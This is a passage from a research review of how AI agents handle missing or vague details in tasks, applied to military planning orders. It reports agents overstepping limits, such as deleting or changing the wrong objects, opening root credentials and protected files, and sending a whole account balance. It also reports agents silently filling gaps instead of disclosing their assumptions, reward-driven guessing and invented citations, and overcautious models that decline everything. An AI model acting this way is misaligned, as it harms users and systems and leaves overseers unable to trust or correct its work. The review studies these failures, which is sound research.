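Current models learned from rewards that do not follow this comparison. Developers train a model to predict text, then adjust it with rewards, which make high-scoring responses more likely, and compare versions on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) likens the model to a student in an exam that gives no marks for a blank. Most benchmarks award 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including a request for clarification. A guess that is right with probability p scores p on average, so even a wild guess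 scores better on average than a question. Because a question scores the same as a wrong answer, c equals L in the terms used above, so (1 − p)L can never exceed c and asking is never the better choice.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no points for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's software patch passes a set of tests. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence level stated in the task. A guess then has a positive expected score only if p exceeds t. For the river boundary, the right threshold is 1 − c/L = 0.85, which gives a penalty of about 5.7 points. A commander could write the same threshold into an order, although Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can follow one reliably.

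Their proof concerns the best strategy for a test-taker who already has some belief about the answer. It does not show what a particular training run will produce, and it does not cover ambiguous requests. Their example of such a request is a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Their argument still plausibly extends to gaps in orders, because benchmarks typically give the model a complete question and judge only its final answer, as *When and What to Ask* (2026) observes. A model trained on such tasks has little chance to learn that asking a question can improve the result.

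Human raters may also push models towards guessing. In a common form of training, raters see a conversation and rank several possible next replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that raters prefer a complete answer that presumes too much over a clarifying question, because they never see the better answer the question would have led to. A brigade officer who compared a finished plan with a one-line query might also prefer the plan.

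Zhang and colleagues call this explanation speculation, but they tested a remedy based on it. Simulated users answered each question a model asked and then judged its next reply. In three small models, this method raised a standard accuracy score by roughly five points compared with using labels from a reward model trained on single replies. Those models always asked, so the gain came from better questions. In a separate test, a model that could either ask or answer asked about 12 per cent of the time before training on the longer exchanges and 56 per cent after. The explanation predicts such a rise, although no human raters took part.

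### Tests of the training explanation

In its Model Spec, a public account of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wants them to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". If the models guess anyway, their training may be rewarding something other than what OpenAI intends.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) followed a model through training on people's preferences between pairs of replies. The longer the training ran, the less the model's use of clarifying questions and similar checks on understanding agreed with human practice (average correlation −0.79). Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) studied invented references, which resemble unstated assumptions in that the model fills a blank with something plausible. Across twelve openly available models at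 different stages of training, the rate of invented references was 4.8 per cent before the later training stages and 56.7 per cent after them. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the later-stage models but not in the three original base models. A planning template with an empty box for engineers might similarly lead a model to invent an entry.

Naboulsi is cautious about the cause because the study predicted that the rise would be steepest where inventing a reference was most tempting, and it was not. The models may just have been following the instruction to supply sources. To identify the cause, researchers would have to change the reward during training and observe the effect.

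Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained two small models on factual questions from real search queries under different rewards. Before this training, the models declined to answer 6.0 and 32.5 per cent of the questions. When a correct answer earned 1 and everything else earned 0, both stopped declining. When a wrong answer lost a point and "I don't know" scored 0, they declined 53.6 and 83.0 per cent of the time. This is the strongest evidence that right-or-wrong grading trains models to guess. Developers might still keep such grading because the first model answered 56.3 per cent of the questions correctly under it and 34.9 per cent under the penalty, so a developer who looked only at correct answers would choose the model that guesses.

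Other rewards make models too reluctant to answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), one small model went from almost never saying "I don't know" to always saying it as the reward for doing so rose from −0.5 to 0.3. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a model with no penalty for declining answerable questions became far too cautious, and that adding a penalty largely corrected this. Developers can evidently move a model anywhere between answering almost everything and answering nothing, so an agent's readiness to guess depends at least partly on how they choose to train it.

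A model that has learned to say "I don't know" has not necessarily learned to ask whether the battalion should cross the river. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, blame rewards when models answer questions they can recognise as ambiguous, but they did not test this by varying the reward. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence. The researchers removed details from full descriptions of images and rewarded a model for the share of the missing details it recovered by asking a simulated user. In a test with 76 real people, the trained model produced images closer to the target than the original model did, and it asked fewer questions. The reward had taught it which questions were worth asking, though the study covered only images.

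## Experiments that remove details from a task

If training rewards guessing, agents should often carry on when a task lacks something they need. Researchers test this by writing a complete task, deleting one detail or making it vague, and running the same agents on both versions. Because the rest of the task stays the same, they can attribute a change in behaviour to that edit. The tasks are all civilian. In most of them the agent acts directly on files or computer systems, while a military planning agent usually writes a plan that officers read before anyone carries it out.

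### Two benchmarks and what they remove

Huang and colleagues adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory, transcribing audio and scheduling a meeting. For each task they wrote a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 in four harnesses. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs (48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3). A run succeeds only if it is both completed, meaning the agent produces the intended result through the required steps, and compliant, meaning it breaks none of the constraints in the complete version.

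Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 kinds of task in software operations, such as deleting an old branch of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They modelled each task on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour, including the deletion of GitLab's production database in 2017. They varied how clearly the instruction states the action (four levels), how precisely it identifies the object (four levels), and whether it directs the action at a contained system or a shared one, where a mistake spreads and nobody can undo it (two levels). This gives 32 wordings of each task and 2,208 prompts in total. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4 in the OpenCode harness. They also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in Codex, the harnesses made by those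 models' developers. After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state to check whether the agent had changed the right object and nothing else.

Neither benchmark records whether an agent that continued without asking a question had noticed the gap or reported its assumption. Some of these agents may therefore have stated their assumptions.

The details that the researchers removed correspond only roughly to the four gaps in a military order:

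| Gap in the order | Closest detail removed | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The required result, or a clear statement of the action | An order may give the task and omit only the reason for it |
| Timing | None | No direct test |
| Boundaries | What the agent may read or change | The limits concern data and systems instead of ground |
| Available forces | The source to use, or the object to act on | An agent can see the candidate files, but may not know which units will come |

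### Missing goals

With complete information, the agents in AM-Bench completed 77.0 per cent of runs and succeeded in 76.5 per cent. With an ambiguous goal, they completed 25.9 per cent and succeeded in 25.0 per cent. With the goal missing, they completed 13.8 per cent and succeeded in 12.5 per cent. Whether the goal was ambiguous or missing, they still respected the constraints in more than 92 per cent of runs, so they usually failed by leaving the task unfinished. With the goal missing, 80.0 per cent of runs ended unfinished with no constraint broken.

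In one task, the complete instructions are to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The ambiguous instructions are to produce a suitable summary of the file. The version with the goal missing includes the file's name and a list of what the agent must not open, but not what to do with the file. An agent could complete that version only by luck, so the best response is to ask. Agents asked in 31.8 per cent of runs with the goal missing and 13.2 per cent of runs with the goal ambiguous. Nobody replied, so a run in which the agent asked and then waited counts as incomplete.

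Many agents stopped without asking a question. Huang and colleagues looked closely at GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, which made 141 runs on 47 tasks with the goal missing. In 112 of these runs, it broke no constraint but did not finish the task. It asked a question in 55 of those 112 runs and asked nothing in the other 57. An officer who received neither a plan nor a question from a planning agent could not tell that the order was at fault.

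Missing details are generally harder to notice than ambiguous ones, but a missing goal seems to be an exception. It leaves the agent with nothing to do, and agents asked about it more than twice as often as about a vague goal. A busy headquarters is more likely to write a vague goal than to leave it out, and agents asked about the vague goal in only about one run in eight.

Vague wording had a milder effect in UnderSpecBench, where the instruction always indicated some action. As Ji and colleagues made the intended action less clear, agents went from acting in 72.3 per cent of runs to 58.5 per cent. When they acted, they did the right thing and nothing more in 50.9 per cent of runs at first, but in only 29.4 per cent at the vaguest level. Vagueness may not explain the whole drop, because the vaguer wordings also added hints that the system was in live use. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code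 asked a question in 30.2 per cent of runs at the clearest level, 63.1 per cent at the third level and 49.6 per cent at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a very vague instruction gives the agent nothing specific to ask about.

These tests remove the part of a mission that the Army calls the "what", while an order with a gap in its purpose often omits only the "why". An agent that has to block Route Blue can plan the block without knowing whom it protects, and the order looks complete. The agent may therefore behave more like those that had a goal but no constraints, which mostly continued with the task, than like those that had no goal.

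### Unstated limits

When constraints were ambiguous, the agents in AM-Bench completed 72.3 per cent of runs, complied in 46.6 per cent and succeeded in 33.7 per cent. When constraints were missing, they completed 77.5 per cent, about as many as with full information, but complied in 4.7 per cent and never succeeded. They asked a question in 5.8 per cent of runs with ambiguous constraints and 4.9 per cent of runs with missing ones. In a task to create a storage bucket for files, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness finished all three runs with complete information and all three with the constraints missing. In each run with missing constraints, it also opened the account profile and the root credentials.

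The zero is partly due to the experiment's design. Huang and colleagues scored every run against the constraints in the complete version, including those the agent never saw. In the meeting-scheduling task, the complete version forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these expose private data. The version without the constraints removes both the prohibition and the warnings. It also tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that appears useful, and the instructions for drafting the tasks allowed similar invitations in other tasks. An agent that followed these instructions would open the files and fail, and a person new to the job might too. The result shows that agents did not work out hidden rules, but it is poor evidence that they are reckless.

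The ambiguous version is a fairer test. It still forbids the agent to retrieve clearly secret material, but it describes the protected files as part of preparing the final submission. The agents had a reason to hesitate, but they broke a constraint in more than half of the runs. Telling the agent to decide for itself whether it needed the profile may still have discouraged it from asking questions.

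Research on coding agents that do more than the user asked provides a cleaner example of deletion. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users seldom list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer it from context. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports on a benchmark of this behaviour with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. When the experimenters deleted the statement of what the agent had permission to do, Claude Code took unrequested actions in 17.1 per cent of runs, up from 0.0 per cent. In the rest, roughly five runs out of six, it stayed within limits that nobody had stated. The gap between this result and the 95 per cent of runs that broke a missing constraint in AM-Bench suggests that the rate depends heavily on what the agent can reach and how inviting it looks.

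Huang and colleagues estimate how often agents would have succeeded if every agent that asked had received the missing information and then performed as it did on the complete task. Success would rise from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent with the goal missing, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent with constraints missing, because so few agents asked. The estimate leaves out any damage an agent did before asking.

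A battalion order with a missing constraint might fail to mention that the far bank of a river belongs to another unit. The agent can then produce a complete plan that crosses the river. An officer who checks only whether the plan achieves the task would pass it, just as a test that scored only completion would have rated agents that lacked a constraint as highly as fully informed ones.

### Unclear objects and sources

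The context that Huang and colleagues removed includes which records to use and where to submit the result. With ambiguous context, agents completed 30.4 per cent of runs, succeeded in 27.8 per cent and asked questions in 11.7 per cent. With missing context, the figures were 21.0, 19.4 and 15.6 per cent. Agents also used more tokens (the units in which models read and write text) than in any other condition, averaging 181,000 per run with ambiguous context and 166,000 with missing context, compared with 107,000 when the task was complete. Huang and colleagues think that agents may have used the extra tokens to find and compare possible sources. A long search is reasonable when the answer exists somewhere, but it cannot identify which engineers will support a unit if brigade has not yet assigned them.

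UnderSpecBench gives agents instructions that range from naming one object exactly to using a phrase, such as "the old one", that fits several. Agents acted in 70.9 per cent of runs at the clearest level and still acted in 59.5 per cent at the vaguest. Among runs in which they acted, the share that was entirely correct fell from 67.9 to 8.6 per cent, and the share in which they changed a wrong object rose from 9.6 to 75.1 per cent. Ji and colleagues report from the logs that agents inferred a plausible object from what they found around them and acted on it without confirming.

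The p from the earlier comparison between guessing and asking was very low in these runs, but agents still mostly guessed. They asked more often as the object became less clear. Ji and colleagues think this is because the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. An agent given the order "Engineers will support" could do the same if its unit list shows two engineer companies. If the list shows only one, the agent sees no choice to ask about, and neither benchmark tests that case separately.

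Another weakness of the comparison with military forces is that the experimenters chose phrases that fitted several objects and accepted only one safe action per task, which made a wrong guess likely. A real unit list may contain one obvious candidate, such as the company that always supports the battalion.

### Cues about damage

Across all 32 wordings, the agents in UnderSpecBench changed a wrong object, did more than the task needed, or both in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination of model and harness. As a share of all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing, the range is 27.0 to 46.3 per cent.

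An agent that considered L, the loss from a wrong guess, would act less readily when L was large. Ji and colleagues tested this by having agents face the same action on either a contained system or a shared, live one. Agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs on the contained system and 64.0 per cent on the live one. When they acted, they were entirely correct in 42.4 and 43.0 per cent of runs, respectively. Outright refusals rose from 0.5 per cent of runs on the contained system to 1.0 per cent on the live one.

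This test had only two levels, and only the wording conveyed the danger, since the underlying computer system stayed the same. An agent that inspected the system may have had reason to discount the warning. Still, all five combinations of model and harness barely responded to it. A battalion should not expect an agent to refer the river crossing to brigade merely because a mistake there would be serious, so there is good reason to include the crossing in the commander's list of decisions to refer upwards.

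How often agents exceeded the necessary scope also depended on what they were working on. In tasks that changed one separate thing, such as a branch of code or a build folder, they did so in 14.4 to 37.6 per cent of runs, depending on the category. In tasks on shared systems, the rate was 59.8 per cent for deployment and traffic control and 77.2 per cent for infrastructure and monitoring. A change to a shared system affects more than the object named in the instruction. Similarly, when an engineer company serves three battalions, a plan for one battalion that claims the company for a whole night affects the other two.

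Ji and colleagues turned off the step in which a person approves each action, so their figures don't predict accidents in a system that has that step. Most military planning has a similar step, since an officer signs the order. Their results apply more directly to an agent that updates a timetable or sends a supply request without a person's approval.

### Timing

Of the four gaps, only timing has not been tested directly. Ji and colleagues leave ambiguity about time to future work. Huang and colleagues include scheduling tasks but do not report missing deadlines or durations separately. *LHAW* (2026) is a benchmark of long tasks in which agents can get answers to their questions. Its categories of missing details, based on failures in 33 tasks, are goal, constraint, input and context, with none for time.

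The closest evidence concerns the current date. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) describes tests in which a user resumes a conversation after a break. Agents consulted a clock in 157 of 168 responses (93.5 per cent) when the request omitted the date, and in 30 of 168 (17.9 per cent) when the request gave it. The agents evidently recognised that they needed the date and knew where to find it. A clock fully supplies the missing date, but no instrument can show what brigade meant by "by tomorrow morning".

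Researchers could easily test this directly by giving agents two versions of the Route Blue order, one that requires the road to be closed by 06:00 and one that says only "by tomorrow morning". The march times in each plan would show what deadline the agent had assumed, and the text would show whether it had asked about the deadline or reported its assumption. A second pair of orders could specify or omit how long the block must last.

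### Defaults

When an instruction omits a detail, the agent may take it from the software it is using. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine models control of a simulated desktop computer. In one task, the user wanted to share notes with someone they knew only slightly and did not specify the level of access. The sharing page defaulted to "Full Access", and GPT-4.1 left that setting in place. In another, the request to transfer money was unclear about the amount and the account, and the same model sent the entire balance of $2,350.

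The first case is more instructive for planning. GPT-4.1 didn't have to invent anything, because the page's designer had already filled the gap. A planning system could introduce an assumption in the same way if its form attached every listed engineer unit to the main effort by default. The assumption would then look like an ordinary entry in the plan.

Thirty of the study's 90 tasks depended on an ambiguity or a missing detail. In these tasks, the models on average set out to act on an unsafe or unjustified assumption 74.0 per cent of the time and completed the action 42.6 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4 set out to do so least often, in 56.7 per cent of the tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, in 90.0 per cent. The other models were GPT-5, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview and two small open models.

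These percentages do not estimate how often agents guess in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues tried out tasks on several agents and kept the tasks that reliably produced the behaviour. They also had no complete version of each task for comparison. The standard instructions pushed the agents to proceed. Most were told to try their best before declaring a task impossible, and Computer-Use-Preview was told that the user would not be watching and did not want requests for confirmation. When the researchers added an instruction to consider safety and feasibility and to reflect before each step, the average fell from 74.0 to 58.9 per cent. Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 56.7 to 20.0 per cent, but GPT-5's fell only from 86.6 to 73.3 per cent. How an agent treats a gap therefore depends partly on standing instructions that the officer who writes the order may never see.

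Models also have their own defaults, which can change without anyone editing the order. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 20 requirements for each of three writing tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements, and the researchers checked the output against all 20. Their main comparison used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B.

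In 41.1 per cent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. They reached that rate for 70.7 per cent of requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but for only 22.9 per cent of requirements that apply under a particular condition, such as warning a traveller about the weather. An agent may likewise reproduce the standard layout of an order without being told to, but omit what the battalion should do if the bridge is down.

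Yang and colleagues then replaced each model with a later version from the same family and kept the prompts the same. Performance fell by more than 20 per cent on 5.9 per cent of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely than the May version to produce text that a reader could skim. A staff might learn over several exercises that its agent always treats "by tomorrow morning" as the time by which the road must be shut, and so stop spelling it out. After an update, the agent might treat it as the time to set out, even though the wording of the order had not changed. The study did not test dates or deadlines, but the risk seems the same for any detail that a staff relies on the model to fill in.

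Stating every requirement can make models miss more of them. Models met 98.7 per cent of requirements when each prompt contained only one. With 19 in a prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0 per cent and Llama 3.3 met 79.7 per cent. People were also poor judges of what to include, since the models would have met 65.2 per cent of the requirements that Yang and colleagues took from existing prompts without being told. A staff that wants to keep its orders short would do better to test which details its agent gets wrong than to rely on intuition, and to repeat the test after every update.

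### Differences between models, harnesses and runs

Success on complete tasks was a poor predictor of success on incomplete ones. In AM-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates when the task was complete but the lowest average rates across the six incomplete versions, at 17.0 and 13.6 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average on the incomplete versions, at 24.8 per cent. A command that chose its planning agent by testing it on well-written orders could easily pick one that does worse than others when orders omit details.

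In AM-Bench, how often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model, but nearly all of the variation between harnesses came from one, NullClaw. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6 per cent of runs on incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three. When Huang and colleagues excluded NullClaw, models differed more than harnesses. In UnderSpecBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both of its harnesses (38.3 and 44.5 per cent of runs), and DeepSeek V4 hardly ever asked (1.7 per cent). Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in the Codex harness and 10.5 per cent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues conclude that the tendency to ask comes mainly from the model and that the harness affects whether that tendency leads to a question. They suspect that a built-in tool for questioning the user makes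 the difference, but they did not test this.

The same agent can also respond differently to the same gap. When the goal was ambiguous, a given model and harness succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.7 per cent of tasks, but all three times on only 10.8 per cent. Ten battalions using the same model might therefore not all misread an order in the same way. This variation also makes a rehearsal less informative, because an agent that reads an order correctly in rehearsal may misread it later. When constraints were missing, results did not vary in this way, because no combination of model and harness succeeded even once.

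Models stronger than those tested now exist, including GPT-6 Astra, which Huang and colleagues used to polish their paper but did not test. The older results do not establish whether newer models will handle missing details better or worse. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the reasoning model o3-mini guessed more unstated requirements correctly than Llama 3.3 did. On the ambiguous desktop tasks, though, GPT-5 set out to act on an unjustified assumption in 86.6 per cent of cases, compared with 80.0 per cent for the older GPT-4.1.

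## Experiments on whether agents notice what is missing

An agent that fills a gap without saying so may have overlooked the gap, or noticed it and not mentioned it. AM-Bench and UnderSpecBench did not record which. The difference matters because an agent that notices gaps can list its assumptions if instructed to, while one that overlooks them will produce a short list, which an officer could take to mean that the order was nearly complete.

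### Research agents and vague questions

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* began its study of research agents with omissions that real users had made. For two weeks, three junior researchers put questions from their own work to DR Tulu, an agent that searches the web and writes a report with citations. When a report missed what they wanted, they reworded the question and tried again. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and last questions, the last question added information missing from the first. Of these 176 first questions, 45 per cent lacked a limit on scope, such as a period, place or population, 37 per cent lacked a precise technical term, and 33 per cent lacked a preference about the answer, such as what to compare. Of the three, limits on scope are the closest to the boundaries in a military order.

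A language model then removed the same kinds of detail from complete questions in three existing benchmarks, and two of the study's authors checked the results. DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools answered both versions of each question. Another model read each agent's recorded reasoning and final report and labelled the response Ask, Assume or Unaware. Its labels agreed almost perfectly with human labels on a sample of 192 responses.

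The table gives the percentage of runs with each label, on two of the benchmarks, when the question had lost every kind of detail.

| Agent | Benchmark | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 |
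| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 |

"Unaware" was the most common label for every agent overall, although DR Tulu stated assumptions in slightly more than half of its runs on DeepResearch Bench. When only the scope was missing, no agent asked in more than 1.7 per cent of runs on any benchmark. A question without a limit still reads as complete, as does an order that omits a boundary.

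Because the labels took the agent's reasoning into account, an "unaware" label is better evidence that the agent didn't notice what was missing than an omission from the report would be. The label still depends on what the agent wrote down. An assumption could also have counted as stated if the agent mentioned it only in its reasoning, even though a user who read only the report would never have seen it.

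### Where the missing details came from

The researchers also checked whether each word in an agent's searches came from the user's question, an earlier search, a document the agent had already found, or none of these. When a question lost its scope or technical terms, a smaller share of the search words came from the question, and in most comparisons a larger share had no visible source. Those words most likely came from what the model learned in training, though this is inferred by elimination. Part of the shift also occurs simply because a shorter question has fewer words to trace.

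One question was about the inhaled drug tranexamic acid for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood from the lungs, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In another question, removing "moderate-to-severe" before the name of a skin disease did not lower the answer's perfect score, because DR Tulu discussed severe cases anyway. Whether a guess from training does harm depends on whether the user wanted the usual case. If an order does not state the purpose of a block, a planning agent may similarly plan the kind most common in its training texts, which is little help to a brigade that wants an unusual kind.

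The share of cited documents that supported the agent's claims barely changed between complete questions and the vaguest ones. It went from 50.5 to 50.9 per cent for DR Tulu and from 70.9 to 68.8 per cent for GPT-5.4, where the difference was small enough to be chance. Scores for meeting the user's needs fell by between 26 and 65 per cent over the same change, depending on the agent and benchmark. An officer could therefore check every reference in a plan against the intelligence database, find them all accurate, and still have a plan for the wrong operation.

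### Why runs with stated assumptions scored lower

In three of the four conditions, scores fell further from those on the complete question when agents stated an assumption than when they showed no awareness of a gap.

The researchers suggest that the two groups of runs faced different gaps. An agent may fill a gap without comment when one reading is obvious, and mention the gap when the right reading is in doubt. Suppose an agent silently fills 80 easy gaps and gets 90 per cent right, then states its assumptions on 20 hard ones and gets half right. The stated assumptions are wrong five times as often, even though stating them caused none of the errors. Determining whether errors come from harder gaps or from stating assumptions would require running the same agent on the same questions with and without an instruction to state its assumptions. The study did not do this.

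Nobody in the study read and corrected the stated assumptions, so stating them could not reduce the loss. The result is weak evidence against stating assumptions in a headquarters where officers read them. If the explanation is right, agents tend to flag the places where they are most likely to be wrong, which gives officers a reason to read the assumptions closely.

### Recognition on request

Experiments by Su and Cardie suggest that a model that doesn't ask for clarification may still be able to recognise that a question is ambiguous. They used 1,000 factual questions, of which human annotators had classed 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because several films have the character. In one test, ten models answered the questions, and in another they judged whether each question was ambiguous. GPT-4.1 recognised 75.5 per cent of the ambiguous questions in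 the judging test but asked for clarification on only 0.3 per cent of them in the answering test. None of the ten models asked about more than 4.9 per cent.

Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing", which probably gives the models too much credit, because some of what looks like awareness is a general tendency to answer "ambiguous". GPT-4.1 also classed 51.8 per cent of the clear questions as ambiguous. If it asked for clarification whenever it saw an ambiguity, it would query about half of the clear orders. GPT-4 erred the other way, recognising 94.1 per cent of the clear questions but only 15.0 per cent of the ambiguous ones.

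The judging test also told the models what to look for. An officer who is told that an order may contain a gap reads it differently from one who is busy writing the plan, and the same may be true of a model. The experiment therefore shows that a model can often find an ambiguity when asked, but not whether it had noticed the ambiguity while answering. All ten models are now old; the newest were from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generations.

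In a further test, the models received encyclopaedia passages along with each question, and most of them asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3 to 0.3 per cent. Su and Cardie think that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer. This matters for planning because a planning agent usually works with many maps, unit lists and reports, which may not settle what the commander meant.

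Compared with people, models also attribute ambiguity too often to two things sharing a name and too rarely to an unclear scope. Such an agent might ask which of two engineer companies brigade meant but not how far "east of the river" extends.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also test whether a model registers a problem by examining its hidden states, the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. Du and Hu (2026) did this in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, using maths and programming questions that have no valid answer, such as one asking for the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined. Models often answer such questions anyway.

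Du and Hu paired impossible questions with similar answerable ones and ran them through 11 openly available models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they removed the variation that answerable questions have in common, then computed the average difference between the hidden states of the two groups. They scored new questions by how closely their hidden states pointed in the direction of that difference, before the model had written any of its answer. If one impossible and one answerable question are drawn at random, the impossible one gets the higher score about 94 per cent of the time (an average AUC of 0.939).

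They then compared this direction with the one that earlier research had linked to refusing harmful requests. The cosine between the two averaged 0.087, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. So the models detect that something is wrong, but the mechanism that makes them decline harmful requests hardly responds to it. Both the signal and its separation from refusal were present before the models were trained to follow instructions, and later training did little to reduce the separation.

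Researchers may be able to read a signal that the model doesn't use, so Du and Hu also changed the signal while four of the models were writing. The clearest results came from Mistral-7B. Strengthening the signal made it treat valid questions as faulty 33 to 35 percentage points more often than a random change of the same size did. Weakening the signal made it answer impossible questions that it would otherwise have flagged, an effect of 38 to 44 points. Results for the other three models were mixed, and some produced garbled text under stronger changes.

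An order without a deadline differs because it breaks no rule of logic and has a correct reading that somebody at brigade knows. Du and Hu's closest test to this case used questions about a passage that did not contain the answer. Strengthening the signal in that test had an effect of only 4 to 24 points. They could not reliably measure the effect of weakening it, because the models almost never declined to answer in the first place.

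Two other studies deal more directly with missing details. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models can recognise the flaws in unanswerable questions, such as maths problems that lack a necessary condition, but still fail to decline them. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (*Knowing When Not to Answer*, 2026) trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the hidden states of six models. A probe trained on one collection of maths problems with missing information could pick out such problems in another collection, with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.97.

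The probes did much worse in conversations, which are closer to how a staff works with an agent. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals one requirement at a time. In 74 to 98 per cent of these conversations, probes trained on single questions classified the user's information as sufficient one or two turns too early. Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached an AUC of about 0.93, but a classifier that used only the user's words did as well. The hidden states may therefore have reflected little more than the wording.

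There is fairly good evidence that models detect a missing quantity in a short maths problem. The evidence is much weaker for a long exchange with several requirements, and none of these studies tested orders or plans.

### Searching instead of asking

An agent's actions can also suggest that it has noticed a gap. For *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) wrote 211 multi-step research questions, mainly in Chinese, and made 463 of the steps ambiguous or factually wrong. When an agent asked a well-aimed question, a simulated user gave it a clue.

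In one example, the agent has to identify which game by a certain Chinese studio "won an award", then find the publisher of the earlier game it continues, and so on. Two of the studio's games fit the description. An agent that picks the wrong one still finds a real publisher, and nothing in the later steps reveals the mistake. Tao and colleagues call this silent cascading. A battalion plan that starts from the wrong purpose fails in the same way.

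Nine models all reached 146 of the ambiguous steps, which allows a comparison of what they did there.

| What the agent did | Average success at the step |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed after at most three searches | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |

Asking without searching first was too rare to compare. The share of steps at which a model searched and then asked ranged from 22.6 per cent for Hunyuan 3.0 to 54.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

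Tao and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps searching has often already found several candidates, and that it fails by not turning its doubt into a question. If so, the agent notices that something is missing but does not tell the user. This is a plausible reading of the third row, but hard steps also take more searches, and an agent may keep searching because it has found nothing useful. Because the agents chose their own behaviour, the table cannot show how much better those that guessed would have done if they had asked. The simulated user's clues were also always correct, whereas a brigade's answers may be wrong, especially in the middle of the night.

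The agents were generally better at detecting false statements than descriptions that could refer to several things. Search results contradict a false statement, but they are consistent with each thing an ambiguous description could refer to.

The agents raised more of the ambiguities when the instructions mentioned that questions might be ambiguous and that they could ask. Their average score for detecting ambiguity, which penalises both missed ambiguities and needless questions, rose from 45.3 to 64.9 out of 100. Evidently they had been able to spot more ambiguities than they had raised without the reminder. But the share of research questions they answered correctly rose only from 28.6 to 33.7 per cent.

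### How an early guess outlasts the facts

Noticing a gap and asking about it helps only if the agent then uses the answer. Kamiński and colleagues connected their probe to four models so that each asked a question whenever the probe detected missing information. The questions were timed far better than chance, but the models did not reliably do better than when they answered normally. The researchers attribute most of the remaining shortfall to how models use the clarification they receive.

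In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) used more than 200,000 simulated conversations to test how 15 models handle instructions that arrive in pieces. They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing a program or a database query, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The models scored on average 39 per cent lower than when they received the whole instruction at once. When the same pieces arrived together in a single message, the models kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording accounts for little of the drop.

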